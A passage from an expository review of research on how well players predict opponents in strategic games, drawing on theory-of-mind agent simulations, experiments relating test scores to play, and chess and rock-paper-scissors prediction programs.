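One remedy is to estimate the opponent's level from her behaviour. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, designed a controller for self-driving cars that does this. They did so because a car with a fixed level-*k* rule can behave poorly when the other driver is not at level *k* − 1. The controller starts with a probability for each level the other driver might be at. After each move, it updates these probabilities with Bayes's rule, multiplying each by how likely a driver at that level was to make that move, and rescaling. However, the other driver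 is not trying to mislead the car, as an opponent might.

### Simulated rivals that learn which depth fits

In a contest, both sides estimate each other's depth of reasoning at the same time. The clearest evidence comes from simulations, because a researcher can build two players that differ only in how many steps they can reason. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) ran such contests between agents with different orders of *theory of mind*, the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others believe and want. The order is the number of nested steps, so "she thinks that I think" takes one more than "she thinks".

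A zero-order agent records its opponent's moves, gives more weight to recent ones, and plays the best response to that record. A first-order agent also records its own moves, calculates how a zero-order opponent would respond to them, and prepares a reply. A second-order agent calculates what a first-order opponent would do, and so on.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the opponent has played 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. A zero-order agent plays paper. A first-order agent also looks at its own record of 40% rock, 50% paper and 10% scissors, and calculates that a zero-order opponent would respond with paper. If it has 90% confidence in first-order predictions, it gives that prediction a weight of 0.9 and the opponent's record a weight of 0.1. The combined probability of paper is 93%, so it plays scissors.

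The agents learn how much confidence to place in each order. Confidence *c* starts at zero, and after each round it changes as follows, where λ is the agent's learning speed, between 0 and 1:

$$c \;\leftarrow\; \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda & \text{if the prediction was right} \\ (1-\lambda)\,c & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

A higher order gains confidence only from predictions that no lower order of theory of mind also got right. This makes an agent less likely to overestimate its opponent. (Human players seem to adjust in a similar way, since those in *Socially smart software agents* adapted their order of reasoning to that of a software opponent.)

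De Weerd and his colleagues used four zero-sum games. The first three were rock-paper-scissors, a five-action game in which each action loses to one other, and a five-action game in which each action loses to two others. The fourth, Limited Bidding, takes more planning. Each player gets tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round for five rounds, and the higher token wins the round. A player who plays the 5 early cannot lose that round but has weaker tokens for the rest. Random play averages zero in this game too.

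In all four games, first-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents and second-order agents clearly beat first-order agents, but de Weerd and colleagues found little further advantage in third-order reasoning. In Limited Bidding, third-order agents averaged close to zero against second-order ones over millions of simulated games, and a fourth order helped only in particular circumstances. An earlier paper on the rock-paper-scissors games, *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2012), reports that the second-order advantage holds with more actions to choose from, as long as each action has a single best reply. When two replies would do equally well, an opponent's move is weaker evidence of what the opponent expected.

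De Weerd and Verheij's *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind* explains why third-order agents do so poorly against second-order agents in Limited Bidding. Both agents begin with zero-order play. Each finds that its first-order predictions are coming true, and moves up to first-order play. Second-order predictions then start to come true, so both move up again. The second-order agent now can't predict its opponent at all, because it can't reason at the third order. It loses confidence and falls back to zero-order play. The third-order agent drops to first-order play to take advantage, but the second-order agent can recognise this and regains its confidence. The third-order agent therefore struggles to model its opponent, which keeps changing strategy because its own predictions keep failing.

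Misjudging how fast an opponent learns also hurts an agent's results. These agents assume that the opponent learns at the same speed as they do, and they win most when this is true. A first-order agent in the study still beat zero-order opponents of different speeds on average if its own learning speed was above 0.08. A second-order agent needed at least 0.12 against first-order opponents, and scored about half a point less per game, on a scale from −3 to 3. A third-order agent needed about 0.32 to beat second-order opponents on average, and could still lose to one that learned very slowly.

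Higher-order agents also store more information, so their success might come from memory instead of reasoning. To check this, de Weerd and Verheij gave a zero-order agent a more detailed record of past play, so that it used about as much memory as a second-order agent. The zero-order agent still lost to the second-order agent by an average of 0.2 points a game, even though the second-order agent's model of it was wrong. But matches lasted only 50 games, which may have been too few for the extra memory to help. In plain rock-paper-scissors, theory-of-mind agents don't beat agents with a large memory.

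### A study in which every extra step paid

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, got a result more favourable to deep reasoning. They built agents of five orders, from zero to four, and matched every order against every order, making 25 pairings. Each pairing played 512 trials of hide and seek, a form of matching pennies, and they repeated each simulation 500 times. They measured both payoffs and how well each agent's forecasts tracked its opponent's actual tendencies, so the study shows predictive advantage directly.

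The higher-order agent did better in every unequal pairing. First-order agents predicted zero-order agents very well. Zero-order agents were almost always wrong about first-order agents' next moves, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

Agents of equal order predicted each other no better than chance. At the second order and above, each agent nearly always wrongly concluded that its opponent was exactly one order below it, although both had the same evidence and reasoned equally well.

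An agent also won less as the gap between its order and its opponent's widened. A fourth-order agent won less from a zero-order agent than a first-order agent did. The first-order agent correctly assumes that its opponent is zero-order. The fourth-order agent has to work out which of four orders it is facing and how an opponent of each order learns, so it has more explanations to tell apart using the same record of play. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost, and it arises even though their model does not penalize agents for thinking.

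The same agents also played the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players gain by making the same choice. Two zero-order agents failed to coordinate, as did two first-order agents, but other pairs predicted each other fairly well. Agents gained nothing by reasoning beyond the second order. First-order agents with more sophisticated partners did best, so being the less sophisticated player was a handicap only in competition.

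The two research groups therefore disagree about whether a third-order agent has an advantage over a second-order one. Neither group ran the other's agents, but the most likely explanation is that Devaine's agents can learn more about their opponent. They estimate its order, how fast its beliefs change and how noisy its choices are. De Weerd's agents assume that the opponent learns at their own speed, and when they simulate its reasoning, they keep its confidence in its predictions fixed at 0.8 throughout a match. (Other fixed values above 0.5 made no visible difference.) This makes it hard for them to track a second-order opponent whose confidence repeatedly falls and recovers.

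Every lower-order opponent that Devaine's higher-order agents meet belongs to the exact family of learners they were built to recognise, which is another advantage few real players could expect. Their results are probably close to the most an extra step of reasoning can bring, while de Weerd's are a better guide for a player whose model of the opponent is only roughly right. In both studies, the weaker agents also keep acting on their forecasts however badly they do, although they could protect themselves by choosing at random.

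A weaker player can also make its behavior a less reliable guide to its preferences. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a buyer who first walks to either an apple or an orange, placed at different distances. A seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second purchase. A buyer who can model this seller sometimes makes a misleading first choice to get a better price later. A seller who reasons one step deeper recognizes the deception and learns to reinterpret or disregard the buyer's choice. This protects the seller from being fooled, but if the choice carries little information about the buyer's preferences, the seller cannot recover them by reasoning further.

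### Would deeper reasoners take over?

If extra steps of reasoning pay even slightly, we would expect them to spread, through natural selection or because people copy whoever is doing well. Devaine and colleagues put the payoffs from their simulations into a standard model of evolution, in which types that earn more than average become more common. When agents played only hide and seek, the zero-order agents died out first, then the first-order agents, and so on until only fourth-order agents, the highest order included, were left. When they played only the Battle of the Sexes, the population settled into a mixture of first- and second-order agents. When they played both games, the lower orders prevailed if the Battle of the Sexes made up a large enough share of encounters, and that share was smaller when the games were longer.

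Even a tiny advantage can lead to a complete takeover over enough generations, so a takeover does not show that the advantage was large. The takeover also depends on deeper reasoning carrying no fitness penalty. If a third order of reasoning helps as little as de Weerd's group found, a small penalty would stop it from spreading.

Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, set out conditions under which sophistication spreads even though it takes effort. They note that earlier models, including Stahl's (1993), tended to favour players who were less smart but lucky. In a game that never changes, a player who happens to have the right habit does as well, with less effort, as one who works out the right move.

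So they made the game keep changing. Players move in a fixed order and can see all earlier moves. The outcomes at the end vary from game to game, and a new outcome joins the pool in every period. Each player knows what an outcome is worth to her, but not to the others. Naive players treat every new arrangement of outcomes as a fresh problem and learn from their own payoffs. Sophisticated players work out what the others prefer from what they chose before, and apply this to new arrangements.

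Sophisticated players have much less to learn than naive ones, because they learn how an opponent ranks outcomes instead of learning each game separately. With 100 outcomes and a game that can end in four ways, there are 4,950 pairs of outcomes to rank but 100 million possible games. If new outcomes arrive too fast, nobody has time to learn even the rankings. If they arrive slowly enough, naive players can learn every game. Robalino and Robson prove that at rates in between, a sophisticated strategy takes over the whole population, even if it lowers a player's payoff by a small fixed amount in each game.

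Their result gives a good reason to value reasoning about other minds in unfamiliar situations, where a record of past games is least useful. But it compares players who understand that others have preferences with players who do not, a far bigger difference than the one between near-peers. It also relies on large populations from which players draw a new opponent for each game, so no individual can gain by disguising her preferences. Robalino and Robson point out that a player who was alone in her role might choose against her own preferences to mislead the others. Two rivals who keep facing each other always have that incentive.

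## Do people with higher test scores predict their opponents better?

Researchers can set how deeply simulated rivals reason, but with people they have to measure ability and then see whether it affects how they play. Most experimenters use Raven's Progressive Matrices or a similar test. Each question shows a visual pattern with a missing piece, and the test taker picks the piece that completes it. The puzzles involve no opponent, so a high score can't come from practice at strategic games.

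### Seven more puzzles out of sixty

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave a 60-question Raven test to 780 students at the University of Arizona and split the students in each session at the median score. They then put the students into groups of three, 150 with all three from the same half and 110 mixed. Each student knew which half she and her two opponents came from. The top half had answered seven more questions correctly on average, and the overall mean was about 41, so typical students from the two halves were near-peers.

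Each group played the guessing game for ten rounds. In each round, the student whose number was closest to 70% of the group's average won $6, and tied winners split the prize. After each round, the students saw all three numbers.

Every round pays out $6, so students in a uniform group average $2 a round however able they are, and only the mixed groups can show a payoff advantage. In the first round, the top-half students in these groups earned $0.11 more than the bottom-half students, which could easily be chance. Over ten rounds they earned $3.56 more, which is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.007), and the gap grew as the match went on. The mixed groups contained equal numbers from each half, so the gaps convert directly into approximate chances of winning a round:

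| Rounds | Earnings gap per round | Top half's chance of winning | Bottom half's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.11 | 34% | 32% |
| 1 to 5 | $0.27 | 36% | 31% |
| 6 to 10 | $0.44 | 37% | 30% |
| Last | $0.79 | 40% | 27% |
| All ten | $0.36 | 36% | 30% |

Three equal players would each win 33% of the time. Elo ratings describe contests between two players, but if each player's chance of winning is proportional to her strength, the figures for all ten rounds correspond to a lead of about 35 Elo points for top-half students. A top-half student would then beat a single bottom-half student about 55% of the time. The last round alone would give a lead of nearly 80 points, but one round is a noisy measure.

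### Nearly the same numbers, better timed

Over the ten rounds, the more able students in the mixed groups chose numbers that were on average only 0.4 lower than those of the less able students, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They must therefore have won because their choices suited the particular round better, not because they chose lower numbers in general.

To find out how, Gill and Prowse fitted a version of the level-*k* model in which a level-0 player copies the group's average from the previous round instead of choosing at random. Some players in the model stay at the same level throughout the match, while others, called rule learners, move up one level. They estimated that 60% of the more able students in the mixed groups were rule learners, compared with 28% of the less able. Without rule learners, the model no longer reproduced the widening gap in earnings.

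So the abler students' advantage seems to have grown through learning during play, though the less able students may not have been worse at learning. In uniform groups, 66% of the less able students moved up a level, compared with 63% of the abler ones. Gill and Prowse conjecture, without direct evidence, that losing to abler opponents discouraged the less able students. If so, part of the abler students' payoff advantage came from their opponents' discouragement.

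A player who goes too low can also still win, because with only three players her own number pulls the target down. If both opponents choose 28, any lower number beats them, even 0. Going too low loses her the round only if one opponent picks a number between hers and the other opponent's. For example, 0 loses if the opponents choose 28 and 20. In simulations based on the fitted model, players who reasoned at level 3 or 4 earned the most in every type of group. Most students reasoned at lower levels, so they could have won more by reasoning one step further, even without learning anything about their particular opponents.

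Differences in test scores mattered mostly among students in the top half. For them, a Raven test score one standard deviation higher went with choices 4.0 lower on average. In the bottom half the difference was 0.6, which could have been chance.

### Adjusting to an abler opponent

The model's estimates of how students played against different opponents give clearer evidence about prediction. Abler students reasoned at an average level of 1.97 when both opponents were from the top half, and 1.76 in mixed groups, where they faced fewer such opponents. Less able students averaged 1.63 when both opponents were from the bottom half and 1.52 in mixed groups. That difference could be chance, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if they were adjusting to their opponents, who were abler in the mixed groups. All the students had the same information about their opponents, but apparently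 only the abler ones used it.

Using the information does not guarantee a good forecast. In mixed groups, over the nine rounds the model covers, the abler students earned $4.61 less than the best-performing type of player would have earned in their place, and the less able students earned $7.75 less. Both sets of students underestimated how low they needed to go, the less able students by more.

People may also be capable of more steps of reasoning than they usually take. Gill and Prowse cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues (2012) in which undergraduates who played a guessing game once reasoned at higher levels, on average, when their opponents were graduate students with some experience of the game. Alaoui and Penta (2016) proposed a model that can account for this, in which players choose how deeply to reason by weighing the benefit of thinking further against the effort. A player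 might stop at level 1 because she can't go further, because the prize is too small, or because she doubts that her opponent will go further. Her level is therefore an unreliable guide to how well she could predict her opponent if she had to.

Effort doesn't seem to explain the higher-scoring students' winnings, though. Gill and Prowse (2022), *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking*, examined how long the same 780 students had taken to choose and found no relationship between test scores and average thinking time. Students who generally thought for longer did win more often. But students won less often when they thought for longer than they normally did in the same kind of situation. They were also more likely to raise their number when the group's numbers were falling, so the extra time may have been a sign of confusion.

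Knowing the opponent's ability can also lead to worse outcomes. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. It also disrupted coordination in a version of the Battle of the Sexes where the two meeting places paid nearly the same, because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

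### Forecasting, and acting on the forecast

A player can win the guessing game despite expecting the wrong average, if she then miscalculates in a lucky direction. In *Cognitive Ability and Strategic Sophistication*, Carpenter, Graham and Wolf (2012) distinguished good forecasts from lucky errors by asking players what they expected. In the second of their three experiments, 64 students at Middlebury College played in groups of 20. Each chose a number from 0 to 20, and the target was half the average. Before choosing, each student marked on a chart where she expected the other 19 guesses to fall. There were $25 prizes for the most accurate chart and for the guess closest to the target.

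The average guess was 3.64. Students with above-median Raven scores expected 4.42 on average, while those with below-median scores expected 5.81. Higher-scoring students also predicted the distribution of guesses more accurately. This is evidence that higher test scores go with more accurate forecasts.

But the abler students were also better at using their forecasts. Their guesses were 0.59 away from the best response to their own charts, on average, while those of the less able students were almost 2 away. One can put this difference on the same scale as the forecasting difference. Because the target is half the average, an error of one unit in the forecast moves the guess by only half a unit. The less able students' forecasts were about 1.4 units further off, which accounts for about 0.7 units in the guess. Their responses to those forecasts were about 1.4 units further off. By this rough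 reckoning, about a third of the abler students' advantage was prediction and two thirds was working out what to do about it. (The reckoning uses group averages and ignores the possibility that the two errors sometimes cancelled out.)

Projection may also partly explain the forecasting result. A student who picks a low number because she reasons several steps ahead may assume that others reason as far. She would be about right at a selective college, but in a less sophisticated group the same assumption could make her forecast worse, as it did for the game theorists who chose 0 when the average was 19.

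Carpenter and his colleagues had the same students play a game in which forecasting doesn't matter. Two players take turns adding one, two or three chips to a basket, and whoever adds the 15th wins. It works like Counting-to-21, since a player who reaches 3, 7 and 11 can't lose. Each student moved first against a computer that made no mistakes. Among the more able students, 51% won, compared with 21% of the less able. This gap of 30 percentage points suggests how much calculation alone can help a more able player.

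In their third experiment, the researchers tried to lower ability directly by asking 54 other students to remember a seven-digit number while playing, with $5 for recalling it at the end. These students won an average of 1.07 of three chip games, compared with 1.56 for those with nothing to remember, and were clearly worse at choosing the best response to their own forecasts. They often picked a number nearer to the average they expected than to half of it. Their forecasts were also somewhat less accurate, but the evidence for this was weaker (*p* = 0.08). Since the students in the two experiments had similar Raven scores, the memory task probably caused the differences.

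These results fit a distinction from Fe, Gill and Prowse (2022), as described in *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior* (Gill, Knepper and colleagues, 2024). In games where players try to undercut each other, working out the best response mainly requires cognitive ability, while forming beliefs about the opponent mainly requires theory of mind, which Fe, Gill and Prowse treat as a separate skill. If this is right, a Raven test measures the skill that matters less for prediction, and two people with equal scores could differ considerably in how well they predict an opponent.

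Gill and Prowse have some indirect evidence of this. They measured both personality and ability in 270 of their students. An extra standard deviation on the Raven test raised earnings by $0.11 a round, and an extra standard deviation on a combined measure of agreeableness and emotional stability raised them by $0.13. They cite psychological research that links agreeableness to better theory of mind, but emotional stability could also have helped in other ways, such as keeping a player steady after a loss.

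Gill and colleagues tested a different skill, judgement in awkward work situations, in 141 students who played the same three-person game. Students with better judgement tended to reason at higher levels, but the effect was about half as large as that of the matrix test. After adjusting for matrix scores, the effect of judgement shrank and could have been due to chance. Practical and interpersonal skill therefore seemed to add little to analytical intelligence for this kind of reasoning.

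### Carrying out a plan without slips

In longer games, a player can also lose money by failing to do what she intended. The evidence comes mainly from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, both players get 48 points a round if they cooperate and 25 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. After each round, the match has a 75% chance of continuing.

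Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had people play such games in groups whose members were of similar intelligence, and only the more intelligent groups settled into cooperation. In a later study, *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma* (2022), they emphasise attention and working memory, and attribute the effect of intelligence largely to errors in carrying out a strategy. This explanation is quite different from better forecasting, because two players with identical beliefs about each other could still earn different amounts.

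Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, treat a strategy as a finite automaton and distinguish two kinds of error. In tit-for-tat, for example, a player cooperates at first and then copies her partner's last move. She commits an *action error* if she means to cooperate but defects by accident, and a *transition error* if she loses track of what her partner did and so ends up in the wrong state. They interpret Proto's results as showing that intelligence mainly reduces transition errors.

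Their own experiment studied a different trait, consistency. They had 256 people each make 25 choices about dividing points between two accounts, and measured how consistent those choices were. They then split the participants into quarters by consistency, and the people in each quarter played the prisoner's dilemma among themselves. Cooperation rose to nearly 80% in the most consistent quarter, compared with about 50% in the rest. Action errors in the top quarter fell from 8.5% in the first half of the session to 2.4% in the second, while in the rest they fell from 12.5% to 8.5%. Consistency was only mildly correlated with intelligence. Some of the apparent effect of intelligence in other studies might therefore come from consistency, which helps a player earn more whether or not she can predict her opponent.

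A player who makes few slips is easier to predict. This is useful in the prisoner's dilemma because her partner can rely on her. In matching pennies, her opponent can exploit predictability, so making few slips would help her only if she were following a good random sequence.

In *Intelligence in Experimental Economics*, a review of the field, Sofianos (2025) reports that more intelligent people play closer to equilibrium and that a link between ability and error-prone behaviour appears in several studies, some of which Sofianos co-authored. But the guessing game shows that playing closer to equilibrium is not the same as predicting better.

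Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, removed the slips by having software carry out the players' plans, which shows whether ability still affects how people reason about others. In the experiment, 394 students at Purdue University each played 25 matches against changing partners. At the start of each match, they picked one of ten complete strategies, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting, and the program played it for them. In the first and last match, they also estimated what percentage of the others would choose each strategy, and earned money for accurate answers.

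Asking students for their beliefs matters because they can make the same choice for different reasons. A student might always defect because she thinks the others will choose at random, which makes her level 1, or because she expects them to reason that way and defect, which makes her level 2. Gill and Rosokha classified a student as one or the other only when both her choice and her beliefs fitted that level. In the first match, 15% fitted only level 1 and 20% only level 2. Of the rest, about half fitted both levels and half fitted neither.

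Among students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short matrix test were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Experience had a larger effect. After 24 matches of practice, students were 22 points more likely to be at level 2 than in the first match, about the same increase as for a test score 2.4 standard deviations higher. By the last match, higher-scoring students also had modestly more accurate beliefs, but they were no more likely to cooperate.

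The modest link with accuracy is less surprising given that students can reason one step deeper than others and still have a rather distorted picture of them. When cooperation paid least, level-2 students in the first match gave "always defect" an average weight of 56% in their beliefs about level-1 students, only 27% of whom chose it. They were more accurate in expecting most level-1 students to start by defecting.

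Gill and Rosokha's results are compatible with Proto's. Ability had a substantial effect on cooperation when slips were possible. When slips were removed, it still affected students' reasoning but not whether they cooperated. This suggests that making fewer mistakes matters more for results in this game than reasoning more deeply. However, the two studies used different students and procedures, so slips may not account for the whole difference between their results.

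Both Carpenter's and Rosokha's students were also forecasting a crowd, rather than the next move of one opponent who was trying to anticipate them. Forecasting a crowd is probably easier, since individual oddities tend to average out and no single member gains much by being unpredictable.

### Where higher scores made little difference

Some researchers, most notably Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), have found hardly any connection between test scores and strategic play. Gill and Rosokha describe the 2015 results as mostly null. Carpenter and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that neither an IQ test nor the Cognitive Reflection Test (three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers) reliably predicted reasoning up to level 3. So even the link between ability and depth of reasoning that the other studies found may depend on the game or the students.

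Researchers also disagree about when an advantage appears. In Gill and Prowse's first round, the two halves made nearly the same average choices (42.9 and 43.6), and a difference in earnings appeared only as the game was repeated. Schnusenberg and Gallo (2011), in *On Cognitive Ability And Learning In A Beauty Contest*, found the reverse among 166 undergraduates in Florida. Students who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test chose lower numbers in the first round, but their scores made no significant difference in later rounds. Schnusenberg and Gallo concluded that anticipating other players comes from experience and not necessarily from ability.

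An online survey by Carpenter and his colleagues at Middlebury supports the idea of an early advantage. Its 422 respondents each chose one number in a guessing game with a target of half the average. Students in the lowest category of college entrance scores missed the winning number by 25 on average, and those in the highest category by 9. Since the winning number tended to be about 10, many of the low scorers can't have understood the game well. That kind of gap would close once they had seen a round or two, which could explain why the gap Schnusenberg and Gallo found disappeared.

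Schnusenberg and Gallo's experiment was a weaker test of lasting differences than Gill and Prowse's because it had only three rounds and the prize was a small improvement in a course grade. Gill and Prowse's students played ten rounds for money against the same two opponents, so they had more opportunity and more reason to learn. Their results are more relevant to rivals who meet repeatedly, but they reflect learning from feedback, which may not help a player anticipate a new opponent's first move.

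Chess players seem like ideal subjects because they regularly work out their opponents' replies. Economists have tested them on the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. Whoever stops takes the larger share of a pot of money, which grows with each pass. The player with the last move does best by stopping, so the other player, expecting this, should stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so in equilibrium the first player stops immediately, even though both players would usually earn more by passing for a while.

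Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had players at international chess competitions play the game once. Of those who moved first, 69% stopped immediately, including all the grandmasters. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) closely replicated the experiment, with the same game and similar players and stakes, but only 4% stopped immediately, none of them grandmasters. Gill and Prowse, who report both sets of figures, don't explain the discrepancy.

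Chess skill is a questionable measure of intelligence in this game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran a laboratory experiment that compared students with members of local chess clubs, none of whom held an official title. They did not test anyone's intelligence or claim that the chess players were cleverer. Chess players practise working backwards from the end, so a difference between the groups in a game that requires it could come entirely from practice.

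Stopping immediately isn't evidence of good prediction either, because it is the best choice only if the other player would stop at the next turn. A grandmaster who expects her opponent to pass should pass too. If the opponent does pass, she has predicted correctly and made more money than she would have in equilibrium.

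## Are the strongest players also the best forecasters of others' moves?

The best chess programs can beat any grandmaster. If stronger players were better at predicting others' moves, these programs should predict a club player's next move well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. They sorted players into nine groups with ratings from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average is about 1500) and took roughly 500,000 positions from each group's games. They counted how often a program chose the move the human had made. They left out the first few moves, which players often memorise, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

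They tested two conventional engines, meaning programs built to find the best move. Stockfish searches possible continuations, and they limited its search depth. Leela learns by playing against itself, and they used versions from different stages of its training. The table gives each version's accuracy on the group it predicted best.

| Program | Version | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Search depth 1 | 39.1% |
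| Stockfish | Search depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish | Search depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Leela | 1000 on its own rating scale | 26.3% |
| Leela | 2200 | 37.1% |
| Leela | 3200 | 46.0% |
| Maia | Trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia | Trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% |

Stronger engines predicted people's moves better, but the benefit levelled off. Early versions of Leela, which played almost at random, predicted much worse than later ones. The strongest version of Stockfish was generally the best predictor, even of weak players' moves. However, versions with search depths of 11, 13 and 15 differed considerably in strength but hardly at all in accuracy.

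McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia with the same kind of neural network as Leela. They trained it to predict the next human move, using 12 million human games from each rating group instead of self-play games. They report that 12 million games of self-play are enough to make Leela superhuman. So whether a similar network with a similar amount of data learned to play extremely well or to predict human moves depended on whose games it was trained on. Maia's worst result, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, was as good as Leela's best. Letting Maia search ahead, which makes engines of this type strong, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

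### Better networks and more context

Later programs have improved on Maia. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced Maia's separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings into account. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with other programs on the same 884,049 positions from fast games. Maia matched 51.6% of the human moves, Maia-2 52.0% and Maia-3 57.1%. Another program, Allie, which reads a game as a sequence of moves, matched 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, matched 53.7%, more than Maia-2, though it had the advantage of seeing the game's earlier moves.

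Monroe and colleagues trained the network design behind Maia-3 on engine games instead of human games, and this made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. A better learner can therefore improve both forecasting and play. This kind of general ability helps prediction, but only once the learner has human games to learn from.

Knowing more about the situation also helps. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, started with a network that saw only the current position. Showing it the last 20 moves added 5.2 percentage points, and adding the time controls and clock another 2.4, for a total of 55.2%. (The games were slower ones, so this figure isn't comparable with Maia-3's.)

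A player's past games have helped predict their moves less than one might expect. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training *Maia-2*'s network on individual players' games raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, cites earlier work in which such training added four or five percentage points. However, it did not work with 1,000 games per player and needed at least 5,000, and few rivals outside chess leave a record that long.

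### Predicting players who calculate

Carlson also found a case where playing strength clearly improves prediction. In his system, Maia-3 lists the 16 moves a human is most likely to make, Stockfish evaluates each one, and a small network trained on human games adjusts the probabilities. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the system was hardly more accurate than Maia-3 alone. For players above 3000 in fast games, it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

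The small network had also been trained on more games by elite players than Maia-3, which could have explained the improvement. Carlson therefore trained two copies on identical data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without, and the copy without them barely improved on Maia-3. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's top prediction was a tactically flawed move that the human avoided. Carlson also found that in the board game Go, search improved predictions of professionals' moves but not of amateurs'.

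This suggests that a forecaster needs enough skill to see the dangers its target sees. More skill than that seems to add little, since letting Stockfish search deeper made almost no difference for players rated between 2800 and 3000 and only a modest difference above that. But the evidence about the very best players comes from just 105 people. Stockfish is also far stronger than all of them, so Carlson's results don't show what a forecaster slightly stronger than its target could do.

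Chess also differs from matching pennies in that a good move usually stays good even if the opponent expects it. A player therefore has little reason to choose a worse move just to be surprising. McIlroy-Young's group and *Maia-2* both report that good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, so stronger players may well be more predictable.

### Which theory predicts people best?

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), the opponent's likely choice matters more. The study covers 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. Participants played 20 games each, with a new opponent every time and no feedback between games, so the data show how people play a game they have never tried.

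Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from the payoff table alone, what share of people would choose each action. They then tested each theory on games it had not been fitted to and measured its improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the network's improvement. Equilibrium achieved 22%, a level-1 model that allowed for random errors and a dislike of risk achieved 82%, and a more elaborate level-2 model achieved 86%. When they let a network adjust the depth of reasoning and the size of the errors to each game, the figure rose to 97%.

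In their 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues report that the network accounted for 92% of the variation in choices between games, the level-1 model for 75% and equilibrium, which assumes the most capable players, for 22%. Someone who knew only how a perfect reasoner would play would have forecast these people badly, but the fairly crude level-1 model, fitted to their choices, did well.

The study left out every game in which equilibrium requires both players to randomise, such as matching pennies and the Holmes game. Being predictable hurts players most in those games, so the network might do much worse on them. Like Carpenter's students, the network predicts how a group of people will play rather than what a single rival will do.

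To predict human play, Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, combined GPT-4o, a language model with broad general knowledge, with fewer than 200 human choices from a single experiment. Each player in the experiment asked for an amount of money and got a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. Manning and Horton prompted copies of GPT-4o with descriptions of different depths of strategic reasoning, then looked for the mixture of copies that best matched the human choices.

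They then tried the mixture on 1,500 new games with 4,500 people. On average, it gave the actions people actually took 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions. It also did 1.38 times as well as equilibrium and 1.48 times as well as the cognitive hierarchy. So the model's general knowledge was not enough by itself, but a small amount of well-chosen data made it much more useful. (GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may need less help.)

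### Machines that count habits

Players who meet the same opponent repeatedly reveal their habits. In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a machine that used this to win at matching pennies. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations by whether the human had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed his choice between them. For each situation, it stored whether he had repeated or switched his choice the last two times that situation arose. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted he would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

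The machine held 16 bits of information about its opponent and didn't model his reasoning. Hagelbarger's machine worked similarly and won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds against people. It won more than half only because people's choices follow patterns, since it would have won about 50% against someone who chose by tossing a coin.

The psychologists Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul have used similar programs for rock-paper-scissors. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes one that counts how often a player repeats her last move, how often she switches to the move that beats it, and how often she switches to the move it beats. Suppose she usually plays paper after rock and scissors after paper. Both moves beat the one before, so after scissors the program expects rock and plays paper.

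In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul had adults play 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each of which exploited a different regularity in the player's moves. To avoid losing, people had to notice how they were being predictable and stop, which they failed to do.

People do better when their opponent has a fixed habit. For *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Brockbank and Vul also had people play against programs that followed a set pattern 90% of the time. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) reanalysed the choices of 218 people who each played 300 rounds against one of seven such programs. The players readily exploited simple patterns, such as playing paper after rock, but struggled when the program's next move depended on more of the game's history.

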